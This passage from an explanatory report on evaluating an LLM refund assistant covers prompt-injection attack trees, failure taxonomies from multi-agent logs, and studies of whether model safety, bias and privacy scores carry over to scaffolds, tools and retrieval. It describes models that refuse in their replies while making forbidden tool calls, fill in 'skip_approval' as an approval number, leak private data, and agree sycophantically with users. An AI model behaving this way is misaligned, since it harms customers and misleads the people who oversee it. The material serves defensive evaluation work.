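where the factors stand for how close the attacker must get (attack vector), how complicated the attack is (attack complexity), what privileges it needs (privileges required), and whether a legitimate user has to do something (user interaction). A simple attack over the internet that needs no account and no help from a victim scores 3.89, the maximum. Where an attacker can choose between steps, the tree takes the highest score, because he will pick the easiest. Where he must complete several, it takes the lowest, because the hardest step is the bottleneck.

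In the prompt-injection example, the attacker's easiest foothold is a clinician's infected computer. This foothold, the delivery of the instruction and the whole path each score 3.89. Securing the computers alone achieves little, because the attacker can take over an account instead, which scores 2.84. Guardrails on the prompts alone lower the path's score to 2.22. Hardening all five footholds lowers it to 1.62, and adding both guardrails and human approval doesn't lower it further, because the footholds are still the bottleneck.

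The conclusion would be different for the refund assistant, because its typical attacker is a customer, and the shop invites customers to write to the model. The attacker already has a foothold that the shop can't remove without closing the chat, so the shop's defences have to make the later steps harder.

The trees also show which attacks share a weakness. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), the same researchers' companion paper, gives the example of outside content that nobody has checked for hidden instructions. Indirect prompt injection and poisoning a reference database both depend on such content, so one fix can weaken both.

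The scores are less trustworthy than the diagrams. Nagaraja and Bahsi took the scores from published software flaws that resemble each step, without carrying out any attacks, and used judgement to decide how much each defence would change them. Once they added the severity of the outcome, many different attacks scored about 7.5 out of 10, and they say the scores are mainly for ranking and comparison. The bottleneck rule, which counts only the hardest step, also undervalues a second barrier. If half of all attackers get past each of two independent steps, only a quarter get past both, but the rule scores the pair the same as one step alone. The case for overlapping safeguards is therefore stronger than these scores suggest. The trees also start from an attacker's goal, so analysts using them would not find the repeated refund, which needs no attacker.

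### What the logs of failed runs add

STPA and attack trees both depend on what an analyst can imagine. Researchers have also used system logs to study failures that have already happened. The largest body of this work concerns multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents divide a task and pass messages to each other.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. Human experts read 150 traces, which are complete logs of a run, and identified 14 types of failure. Their agreement on the labels reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model, whose agreement with the experts was 0.77, then labelled the full set of 1,642 traces.

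System design problems, such as an agent ignoring its instructions or not recognizing when to stop, made up 44.2 percent of the failures. Another 32.3 percent were misalignment between agents, for example when one withholds information or disregards what another has sent. The remaining 23.5 percent were problems with checking the work. The most common single type was repeating a completed step, at 15.7 percent, followed by a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, at 13.2 percent. These percentages are shares of the failures found, so they do not measure how often a system fails.

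A failure type can be common without being important. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) also applied the same categories to successful runs. With the model Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71 percent of successful runs and 59 percent of failed ones, so repetition may often be a normal part of working through a problem. The shop would still have to check which step its refund assistant repeated, because repeating a payment, unlike repeating a search, is harmful.

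Other studies show failures passing from one agent to the next. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents worked on a forecasting question in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. *MASLab* (2025) examined an unusually bad case in which a small model often produced output in the wrong format for the next step. This caused more than half of the errors on two of the three benchmarks. Newer models follow formats more reliably, but the shop should still test how its payment software handles a malformed request.

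*MAESTRO* (2026) reports that failed runs often finish without any error signal. A shop that searches its logs for error messages would miss these failures. To find them, it has to compare the payments with the policy.

The number of logs someone reads also affects which failures they find. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 narrow types within a few broad categories. Random samples of 50 runs contained every broad category but only about 81 percent of the narrow types, and reaching 99 percent took 2,000 runs. The shop's assistant has one model and fewer handoffs, so these figures won't transfer exactly. Still, an employee who reads 50 failed conversations will probably learn the main ways the assistant fails but miss some of the rare ones, which may include the most expensive.

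### Effort, disagreement and missing evidence

These methods take work. The table of controllers above has 11 actions, and each can be unsafe in four ways, so there are 44 entries to consider before anyone looks for causes. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) says that finding unsafe actions depends heavily on the analyst's expertise. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models for the repetitive parts, which could help a team with no safety engineer, though someone would still have to check the output.

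Analysts also disagree, even about failures that have already happened. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people with software-engineering backgrounds labelled failed multi-agent runs after training on shared examples. Their agreement on the main category of failure, measured by kappa, was 0.62, well below the figure Cemri and colleagues report. All three picked the same point of failure in about 74 percent of cases, and at least two did in about 96 percent. Analysts who have only a diagram of a future system could well disagree more, so the shop should have two people work separately and then compare their lists.

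The largest gap in the evidence is whether the predicted failures actually happen, since neither Doshi and colleagues nor Nagaraja and Bahsi compared their predictions with the failures of a system in use. A fair trial would have one team analyse an assistant before launch, record its failures for six months, and count how many the team had predicted. Until someone does this, the case for STPA is that it leads analysts to plausible failures that a list can miss, as it did with the shared database. That justifies spending a few days on the analysis, though the result may still be incomplete.

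### Three requirements for the refund assistant

The shop can now replace "the assistant should handle refunds safely" with statements that a tester can check. The time limits and shares below are examples, and each shop would choose its own.

1. The assistant pays a refund only if the policy that applied on the purchase date allows it, and the total refunded on an item, by the assistant and employees together, never exceeds its price. The payment ledger shows any breach. An injected instruction, an outdated policy and a repeated payment all count, since the requirement does not mention causes.

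2. When a customer asks for a refund that the policy allows, then within 24 hours either she has been paid or an employee has her case. An assistant that forwarded every request would satisfy this, so the shop adds that it may forward no more than one request in five among those of $100 or less.

3. No reply or email from the assistant contains personal or order data from any account except the one logged in, and the assistant sends email only to that account's registered address. A tester can check this by searching the outgoing text for other customers' details. A thief who logs in with a stolen password would not breach it, so account security needs a requirement of its own.

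## How a model's safety scores change when it is placed inside a system

The shop's three requirements apply to the whole refund assistant, but developers usually publish safety scores from tests of the model alone. To find out how much those scores reveal about a system, researchers have tested the same models both alone and with a scaffold, tools or a retriever.

### Three meanings of transfer

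Transfer is the degree to which a score for a model predicts the same property of a system that contains the model. Suppose that model A, tested alone, stands firm against 90 of 100 customers who wrongly insist on a refund, while model B stands firm against 80. (These figures are made up.)

If the assistant built on A also stands firm against about 90 customers, the level of the score has transferred. The shop needs this kind of transfer if it wants to estimate its losses from the developer's figures. If the assistant scores 70 with A and 60 with B, the level has dropped but the ranking is the same, which is enough for choosing between the two models. The last kind of transfer is whether a change in the model's score also changes the assistant's. If the developer retrains A so that it scores 95 alone, the shop wants to know whether its assistant will improve too. A stable ranking doesn't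 guarantee that it will, because models from different companies differ in many ways at once, while a retrained model may have improved only on the kind of question in the test.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well a ranking survives:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the number of places each model moves between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

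### The same questions through three scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, asked six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. The models were the February 2026 versions of Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The questions came from four benchmarks. One tests for social bias (BBQ), one for repeating common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and one for refusing dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones that sound dangerous. The last tests for sycophancy by having a user with stated views ask for an opinion. The study produced 60,112 scored answers.

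The scaffolds worked as follows:

- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and tool calls for up to five rounds. The tools were a calculator, a notepad and a search of the prompt itself.
- The multi-agent scaffold adds a critic. The model answers, a second copy of it checks the answer for safety and accuracy, and the first copy may revise once.
- Map-reduce splits the question into sub-questions. Separate calls to the model, known as workers, each answer one sub-question without seeing the original. A final call, which does see the original, combines their answers.

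Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9 percent of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1 percent under ReAct, 75.0 percent with the critic and 68.6 percent under map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat scores within 2 percentage points of each other as equivalent. The whole 90 percent confidence interval for a scaffold's difference had to lie within that margin, so a small, noisy study could not pass just by failing to find a difference. ReAct and the critic both passed, with intervals of −1.19 to −0.30 points and −1.37 to −0.28 points. Both probably made the answers slightly less safe, but by less than the amount Gringras had chosen as important.

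Accuracy changed more on some kinds of questions than the averages show. Some BBQ passages contain the answer and others don't, and when they don't, the correct response is "unknown". The critic raised accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 96.8 to 98.6 percent but lowered it on the answerable ones from 84.9 to 67.9 percent. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls at four and varied only the instructions. Mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Forceful instructions to look for bias lowered it in all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral, and the models said "unknown" more often when the passage did contain the answer. Similarly, a critic that looks for fraud could make the refund assistant turn down more honest customers.

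### Why map-reduce lost 7.3 points

The loss under map-reduce amounts to one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. TruthfulQA suffered most, falling from 83.5 to 64.2 percent.

Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options. Gringras recorded 150 map-reduce runs on three of the models. In 75 runs, the text to be split contained answer options, but at most five workers in any given position received them. The other workers treated their sub-questions as open-ended, and the final call had to turn their answers into a choice.

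To check this explanation, Gringras gave the options back to every worker and retested five models on 200 questions. Opus had answered 189 safely when asked directly and 157 under map-reduce. With the options restored, it answered 186 safely, recovering 29 of the 32 safe answers it had lost, or about 91 percent. DeepSeek recovered 66 percent of its loss, Mistral 63 percent and GPT-5.2 40 percent. Llama 4 recovered nothing. The missing options seem to explain most of the loss for some models, but there must be other causes.

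You also can't tell much about how a scaffold will behave from its name. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building such systems, has its own map-reduce, whose workers do see the original question. DeepSeek's score fell 4 points on 50 BBQ questions with LangChain's version, and 28 points with Gringras's. A shop whose scaffold splits up refund requests should check whether the worker that reads the policy is still told that the headphones are faulty.

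### Opposite movements on sycophancy

The average is most misleading on the sycophancy benchmark, where it rose by only 0.4 points under map-reduce while individual models' scores changed much more. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model resisted agreeing with the user. Gemini is missing because the provider served a different version of it for these questions.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
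|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |

Opus lost 16.8 points under map-reduce, while Llama 4 gained 18.8. The models rank in the same order in the first three columns, but Opus drops from first to third under map-reduce. A team that chose Opus for its direct score and then built a map-reduce assistant would have done better with GPT-5.2, at least on this property.

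Gringras suggests a possible reason why the scores moved in opposite directions. When a model splits a question into sub-questions, it may leave out the user's political leanings and opinions, so the workers see no user views to agree with. Opus included these details in about half of its cases and Llama 4 in about a quarter. Opus resisted agreeing 46.0 percent of the time when it left them out and 18.7 percent when it included them. But the two groups contained different questions, so the details may not have caused the difference.

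Llama 4's safety improved in some respects under the map-reduce scaffold, but the share of unsafe requests the model refused fell from 94.4 to 83.2 percent.

### The effect of answer format

A customer's request for a refund is open-ended, so Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 questions, using five of the models. Open-ended scores were 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on the sycophancy questions, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test. When the format was held constant, sending the full question to three workers and combining their answers made almost no difference to the overall score.

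The format also changed which model scored best. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy most often in the multiple-choice version, at 57.1 percent to Opus's 42.1, but Opus led the open-ended version by 75.0 to 60.0. Some of this change may come from the grading, because a simple program graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones. Still, anyone comparing two developers' sycophancy scores should first check that both used the same format.

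Gringras's study has other limits. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. Gringras used the same code for every model, published it, and repeated the analysis without Opus, which reduced the loss under map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points. Small choices in prompts or answer extraction could still have favoured Opus, so an independent team should repeat the work with different software. The scaffolds were also simpler than most commercial ones. None had a retriever or memory, and tools such as a calculator and a notepad can't take actions like making payments.

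### When the output is a tool call

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, with mock tools in fields such as pharmaceuticals, finance and employment. In most of the tests, a user tried to make the model do something forbidden, such as export patients' records. For each run, simple rules checked whether the model had attempted a forbidden tool call, and a separate check tested whether its final reply refused the request and kept personal data out. A "GAP" is a run in which the reply refuses but the model has attempted the forbidden call. The refund assistant would show a GAP if it looked up other people's orders and then told the customer that it could not.

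All six models produced such runs, out of 17,420 runs in total. There were 219 such runs even when the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer writes) told the model to check that each action was authorised. How often the models avoided forbidden calls also varied with the wording of the system prompt, by 21 percentage points for the steadiest model and 57 for the most sensitive.

A GAP rate of zero is not necessarily good, because a model that never refuses also scores zero. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data also counted as forbidden, which is a strict standard. The GAP compares a model's words and actions within a single run. It shows that a shop can't judge its assistant by its replies alone, but it doesn't show how well a separate chat test predicts what a model will do with tools.

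Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in 768 matched sets of three. Each set had one prompt for ordinary chat without tools, one that made a similar request with tools available, and one that added pressure to comply. Half of the sets were harmful. They used fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe. For example, a call was unsafe if the model entered "skip_approval" as a required approval number.

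Their main measure, conditioned divergence, covers only the requests that a model refused in chat:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (all requests refused in chat)

In chat, Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests (75.3 percent). When it had tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, a conditioned divergence of about 52 percent.

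The published rates also show how often a model made unsafe calls on requests it had not refused in chat. Qwen made about 209 unsafe calls in total, so the other 59 came from the 95 requests it had not refused, a rate of 62 percent. The table gives the same calculation for all five models, without the added pressure.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call after no chat refusal | Unsafe call, all harmful requests |
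|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% | 54% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 29% | 41% | 35% |

Refusals in chat partly predicted how safely a model acted with tools. Every model was less likely to make an unsafe call if it had refused the matching chat request, and for Llama the rate was less than half as high. But the models ranked differently in the two settings. Qwen refused almost as often as Llama in chat, yet was the worst of the five with tools.

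Command R looks safest partly because it seldom uses tools. It called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools on just 40 percent of harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama. A refund assistant that used tools this rarely would pay few fraudsters, but it would also fail to pay many honest customers.

### Standing instructions and other influences

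Gupta and colleagues repeated their test with a neutral system prompt, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use. Compared with the neutral prompt, the safety prompt lowered conditioned divergence in all five models, but by very different amounts. It fell from 25 to 3 percent in Gemma, from 37 to 11 in Llama and from 63 to 39 in Qwen, but only from 25 to 23 in Mistral. The tool-use prompt roughly doubled the figure for Mistral and Command R but did not raise it for the other three. Rewriting the system prompt can therefore change how safe an assistant is, and even which model is safest, without any change to the model.

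These results are less certain than the percentages suggest. All five models are open-weight, and most are small. The test gave each model a list of tools but no memory or planning, and did not execute the tool calls. The chat prompts did not mention tools, while the tool prompts named the ones to use, so some of the divergence may come from the wording. To guard against this, Cartagena and Teixeira included prompts that state only a goal, and a repeat of Gupta and colleagues' test should do the same.

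### When a change to the model reaches the system

None of these studies compares a model before and after retraining, both alone and inside a system. The closest evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues, who altered the models at run time. In each model they located a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that differs between harmful and harmless requests. They removed it and measured the effect both in chat and when the models used tools.

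In Command R, removing the pattern cut chat refusals from 68 to 33 percent and raised unsafe tool calls from 12 to 18 percent. In Qwen, it unexpectedly raised refusals from 78 to 94 percent, and unsafe calls fell from 46 to 23.5 percent. In Mistral, refusals fell from 49 to 33 percent, but unsafe calls rose by only 2.5 points, which could be chance. When removing the pattern made a model refuse less in chat, it therefore tended to make the model less safe with tools, and vice versa. But the size of the change in chat was a poor predictor of the size of the change with tools, since Command R's refusals fell by 35 points while its unsafe calls rose by only 6.

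Retraining may work differently from this kind of laboratory edit. When the researchers strengthened the pattern enough to stop nearly all unsafe calls in Mistral and Llama, the models also stopped making 87 to 90 percent of their harmless calls, a side effect that a chat test would miss. An upgrade that makes a model more cautious could likewise make the refund assistant refuse refunds that customers are owed.

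### When the system retrieves documents

Adding a retriever can make a model less safe, even when the developer has chosen the source of the text it supplies. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) gave eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first alone and then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a standard search method ranked highest. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently with the paragraphs, and unsafe answers generally became much more common. Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent.

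Harmful documents could not account for most of this increase. Two language models judged that 94.7 percent of the sets of retrieved documents contained no harmful answer, yet Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9 percent of the time with those sets. When An and colleagues read a sample, they found that models sometimes used harmless information in harmful ways. One model used a passage about police tracking cars by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, models added dangerous information that was not in the documents, despite instructions to use only those documents.

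The refund assistant's document store could cause a similar problem. Suppose it contains a staff guide to spotting false claims about missing parcels. The guide is harmless when employees use it, but the assistant might use it to tell a customer which claims the shop doesn't check.

The models mostly kept their safety ranking when placed inside a system. The two rankings that An and colleagues published have a rank correlation of about 0.83. The main exception was Gemma-7B, which rose from sixth safest to second. But it also refused 22 percent of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, so it looked safe partly because it was bad at using the documents.

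In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) let models decide when to search. On one test of harmful requests, the small model Qwen2.5-3B refused 96 percent when it worked alone and 68 percent when it could search Wikipedia. With web search it refused 55 percent in one software framework and 82 percent in another, so the refusal rate depended on the framework as well as the search. Adding safety instructions had mixed results, although Yu and colleagues conclude that it fails to solve the problem. On the same test, the instructions raised Llama 3.2's refusals with Wikipedia from 86 to 97 percent, close to its original 98 percent, but GPT-4o-mini refused less often with the instructions than without them.

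Later work supports only part of An and colleagues' conclusion. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions. The researchers chose the documents themselves, so search quality could not affect the results. Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct harmful answer to 6.4 percent of the questions without documents and 41.3 percent when a document contained the answer. The figure was 4.3 percent with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and 0.3 percent with unrelated documents.

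All five models gave harmful responses most often when a document contained the answer. On-topic documents without the answer clearly raised the rate of harmful responses only in Qwen-2.5-7B, though there was a slight rise in Phi-4. Safe documents can therefore make a model less safe, as An and colleagues found, but this depends on the model. The two studies used different models and chose documents differently, and either difference could explain their differing results.

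Adding documents changed only part of the safety ranking. Phi-4 remained the safest model and Llama the second safest, but Qwen fell from third safest to least safe when the documents contained the answer. Each model looked safest when its documents were unrelated to the question, partly because of replies that the information couldn't be found. This is weak evidence of safety, since the same models might have answered if the retriever had worked better.

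### Small averages and large gaps

Gringras found that two scaffolds hardly changed the average safety score. Gupta and colleagues found that up to half of a model's refusals did not carry over to tool calls, which conflicts with Gringras's result less than it seems to.

One reason is that the two measures count different things. In an average, improvements and losses cancel out. Gringras compared 46,354 pairs of direct and scaffolded answers to the same question and found that the classification differed in 14.8 percent of pairs, even though most of the average changes were small. Conditioned divergence considers only requests the model initially refused, so it counts every loss and no improvements, and can't show whether tools make a model less safe overall. Mistral-7B failed to refuse 57 percent of harmful requests in chat but made unsafe calls on only 35 percent with tools. These figures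 aren't directly comparable, since a reply that doesn't refuse may still be harmless, but they illustrate why high divergence doesn't necessarily mean more harm overall.

The tasks also differed. In Gringras's scaffolds, the model still answered questions, and its tools could not harm anyone. In the other two studies, the model could request a patient's record or a money transfer. Gupta and colleagues point out that developers train and test refusal mostly on text, which may be why it carries over poorly to tool calls. Their prompts named the tools, which may have widened the gap between text and tool calls.

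The table gives the rank correlations that follow from the published results. Each row compares the order of the models in two conditions.

| Comparison | Number of models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, direct and ReAct | 5 | 1.0 |
| Sycophancy, direct and critic | 5 | 1.0 |
| Sycophancy, direct and map-reduce | 5 | 0.5 |
| Sycophancy, multiple-choice and open-ended | 5 | 0.8 |
| Harmful questions, without and with retrieval | 11 | 0.83 |
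| Harmful requests, chat refusals and few unsafe tool calls | 5 | −0.1 |

With only five models, a value such as 0.5 or −0.1 could easily arise by chance. Two random orders of five models have a 1 in 120 chance of matching exactly, so the perfect scores are harder to attribute to chance. The rankings held up best where the model received the whole question and had to answer it in the same form, and worst where the system dropped part of the question or the output became an action. The refund assistant's most serious failures are actions, so its developer's chat scores are weak evidence about them. Bias, privacy and accuracy scores may carry over differently, so each needs to be checked separately.

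### Comparing models inside one fixed system

A fixed-scaffold protocol would make comparisons between models fairer. Every model runs with the same prompts, tools and step limit, so a difference in results is easier to trace to the models. The tester can then publish an alignment profile, which shows how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. It gives a separate score for each property and each kind of evidence, such as the model alone, a single reply, a whole conversation or real use. A single total would have hidden that Llama 4 became less sycophantic under map-reduce but also refused fewer unsafe requests.

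A scaffold can favor one model over another even when both are tested in it. Gringras's map-reduce scaffold suited Llama 4 and hurt Opus on sycophancy, so a ranking from that scaffold would mislead a shop that used another. The most useful scaffold for the refund shop's tests is its own. The shop could run three candidate models through the same scripted conversations, using its real policy documents, its standing instructions and a copy of the payment tool, and record wrong refunds, wrong refusals and leaked data separately for each model.

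The developers' scores can still help the shop decide which models to try. In An and colleagues' test, the three least safe models were the same, in the same order, with and without retrieval. Llama 4 had the lowest sycophancy score both when tested directly and under all three of Gringras's scaffolds. Mistral-7B, which refused least in chat, made the second-highest number of unsafe tool calls. High scores were less dependable, as the results for Qwen3-14B and Opus showed. On this limited evidence, the shop can reasonably drop a model that does very badly alone, but it should test one that does well before letting it pay refunds.

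## Which measures of bias, privacy, accuracy and prompt injection carry over to systems

A model's refusals in chat are weak evidence of how safely it will use tools. The refund assistant could also treat some customers worse than others, reveal an address, misstate the policy, or obey an instruction hidden in a message. Model-level tests exist for each of these failures, but some predict a finished system's behaviour much better than others.

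### Bias in words and bias in decisions

Researchers measure intrinsic bias inside the model and application bias in how a finished application affects different groups of people. For many years they mostly measured intrinsic bias because it was easier.

Older language software turned each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together. The most common intrinsic measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), checks whether some words are suspiciously close to others. For a word w and two lists of words, such as career words (A) and family words (B), it calculates

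s(w, A, B) = average similarity of w to the words in A − average similarity of w to the words in B

The test adds up these scores for a list of male words and subtracts the total for a list of female words. A large positive result means the male words lie closer to career words than the female words do.

Application bias is a difference in how often a system makes errors for different groups. A hiring program has this bias if it wrongly rejects a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men. For the refund assistant, the shop could compare the share of customers in each group who receive a refund they are owed. If, hypothetically, 95 of 100 customers who write fluent English receive one, but only 88 of 100 who write it poorly do, the gap is 7 percentage points. WEAT could not detect this gap because it involves no customers or decisions.

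Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) found in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* that reducing intrinsic bias does not reliably reduce application bias, contrary to what many researchers had assumed. They deliberately made embeddings more or less biased, trained applications on them, and measured the bias of both. One application worked out whom a pronoun referred to, and the others detected hate speech in English or Spanish. Across hundreds of trained models, the correlation was moderately high in a handful of conditions and absent or negative in most. A developer could therefore remove the measured bias from the embeddings and leave the application just as unfair.

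Later language models represent a word differently in each sentence, so the result might not have applied to them. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with 19 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They measured how much each score varied between groups, such as races or religions, and checked whether models with uneven intrinsic scores also had uneven application scores. The application tests covered how the models detected toxic comments and the tone of text they wrote. The 24 correlations published for toxicity and sentiment ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and 13 were negative. None of the five correlations for stereotypes was statistically significant.

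Cao and colleagues also looked for reasons. One intrinsic test used pleasant and unpleasant words, whereas most of the application tests measured toxicity. When the researchers substituted toxic words, its correlation with toxicity in generated text about gender rose from 0.21 to 0.91. That was the best of 12 recalculated figures, but the equivalent figure for race stayed at 0.41. Some pairs of tests also covered different groups of people.

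The application's settings are another reason a model's bias score may not carry over to a system. Using five sample prompts, Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, from 0.5 to 1.0. The share of sentences with a negative tone rose from 4.6 to 15.6 percent. The shop may choose its own assistant's temperature, and the developer's bias score can't reflect that choice.

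*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) found that intrinsic scores also depend heavily on the choice of sentence templates and word lists. The paper recommends avoiding embedding-based measures and testing fairness in the task itself.

### Bias tests that ask questions

Developers now more often test for bias by asking a model questions, which seems closer to real use, though the questions can be odd. BBQ, the bias benchmark that Gringras ran through three scaffolds, includes questions that invite the model to guess about people from very little information. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, point out that hardly any user would ask a model to guess whether an unnamed girl or boy is better at maths. They call such evaluations "trick tests" and compare them with tasks that people do give to models.

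Their three trick tests used single sentences about occupations. For example, a model had to work out whether "she" referred to the physician or the secretary. Their three realistic tasks asked the model to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job, a profile of an imaginary user with that job, and a reading exercise for English learners. They used 40 occupations and counted the male and female characters.

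One of the bias measures, neutrality, is the average distance from an even split:

neutrality = average over occupations of |share of male characters − share of female characters|

If 80 percent of the stories about plumbers feature a man and 80 percent of the stories about nurses feature a woman, the first measure is 0.6 for both jobs, because |0.8 − 0.2| and |0.2 − 0.8| are equal. The second measure, skew, leaves out the absolute value, so plumbers score 0.6, nurses score −0.6, and the average is zero. The same stories can therefore look heavily biased on the first measure and perfectly balanced on the second. The third measure checks whether the characters match the stereotype for each job.

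Lum and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. The middle-sized Llama was the least biased of the three on all three trick tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons (three tasks with three measures each), while a size picked at random would be the least biased in three on average. The results for Flan-PaLM were similar.

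The study covers seven models that are now old, one kind of bias and only two genders, so it can't show that question tests are useless in general. Its other finding, that the realistic tasks also gave different results from each other, may matter more to the shop. The model that wrote the fairest stories didn't necessarily write the fairest exercises. A shop therefore can't assume that a model that seems fair when screening job applications will also be fair when judging refund claims. It has to measure refund decisions, ideally with pairs of conversations that differ only in the customer's name or writing style.

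### What models say about privacy and what they send

Whether sharing information breaches someone's privacy depends on the circumstances. The refund assistant may give a customer's address to the courier, but not to another customer. Researchers often describe such cases with Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. It describes each disclosure by the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient and the conditions of sharing. A change in any one of these can turn a proper disclosure into a breach.

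The easiest test of privacy is to describe a disclosure and ask the model whether it is acceptable. This measures stated privacy, while enacted privacy is what the model reveals as it carries out a task. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured both on the same 493 situations. In one, John asks an assistant to help with an email to his manager, and his calendar shows a lunch with a recruiter. For the stated test, the model says whether it may share this information. For the enacted test, it receives the log of an agent that has already read the calendar, and writes the email.

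Claude 3 Sonnet answered 99.8 percent of the questions correctly but leaked the sensitive information in 38.3 percent of the emails and other messages. GPT-4 answered 97.6 percent correctly and leaked in 26.4 percent. Llama-3-8B answered only 31.4 percent correctly but had the lowest leak rate of the nine models, at 21.3 percent.

The published figures imply a rank correlation of −0.75 between answering privacy questions well and leaking little, so the models that gave better answers tended to leak more. This is partly because weaker models sometimes fail at the task and write a useless email that leaks nothing. Among helpful messages alone, the correlation is −0.37, which could easily be chance with only nine models. These results do not show that models with good privacy judgement are worse in practice, but the scores for stated privacy were no help in choosing a model that leaked little.

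The stated test also has a flaw, because the correct answer to every question from Shao and colleagues is "no" and a model that objected to all sharing would score 100 percent. *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) avoids this by pairing each improper disclosure with a proper one that involves the same image. Its 1,026 pairs come in three versions: a bare description, a short story, and the log of an agent at work. Even GPT-5's stated judgments became less accurate as the test came to resemble a working system, falling from 97.3 percent correct on the descriptions to 93.7 percent on the stories and 89.7 percent on the logs.

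The gap between judging and acting was much larger. The published scores for GPT-4o imply that it rejected about 90 percent of the improper disclosures when the researchers asked about the logs. When it had to complete the same tasks, it leaked sensitive content from the image in 90.4 percent of the improper cases and from text in 43.7 percent. The stories made sharing the image necessary for the task, so a model that withheld it could not have done what the user asked. GPT-4o also helped to build the benchmark and graded the results. These features are unlikely to explain the whole gap, which other researchers have also found in tasks without images.

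### Why good judgement does not prevent leaks

One possible explanation is that the model can recognize a privacy norm but does not apply it while doing another task. In *Privacy in Action*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) reran the PrivacyLens cases with an instruction to respect privacy. The model they tested classified private information as sensitive 98.0 percent of the time but leaked it in 33.1 percent of cases. Its written reasoning for the leaks rarely mentioned privacy and dealt only with finishing the task.

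The models then had to list every flow of information and judge each one before acting. GPT-4o's leakage fell from 33.1 to 8.3 percent, while its average helpfulness fell only from 2.69 to 2.45 on a scale from 0 to 3. The extra step supplied no new facts about what was private, so GPT-4o must already have had much of the necessary knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 still leaked in 36 cases. In 18 of them it misjudged the disclosure, and in 11 it leaked despite judging the disclosure correctly.

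*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) similarly found that a simple classifier could detect from a model's internal activity whether a disclosure was appropriate, yet Llama-3.1-8B followed the privacy norm in only 57.5 percent of 200 scenarios. A privacy quiz for a shop's assistant therefore mostly measures knowledge that the assistant may not use.

### The same model leaks more in some frameworks

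In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested current models in complete agents. They built 12 agents from eight models and four agent frameworks (ready-made software that supplies the scaffold around a model). Each agent received the same 936 office tasks, which involved applications such as email, calendars and shared documents. A task counted as a leak if at least one protected item reached somebody who should not have received it.

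The table gives the percentage of tasks with a leak for the four models that ran in two frameworks.

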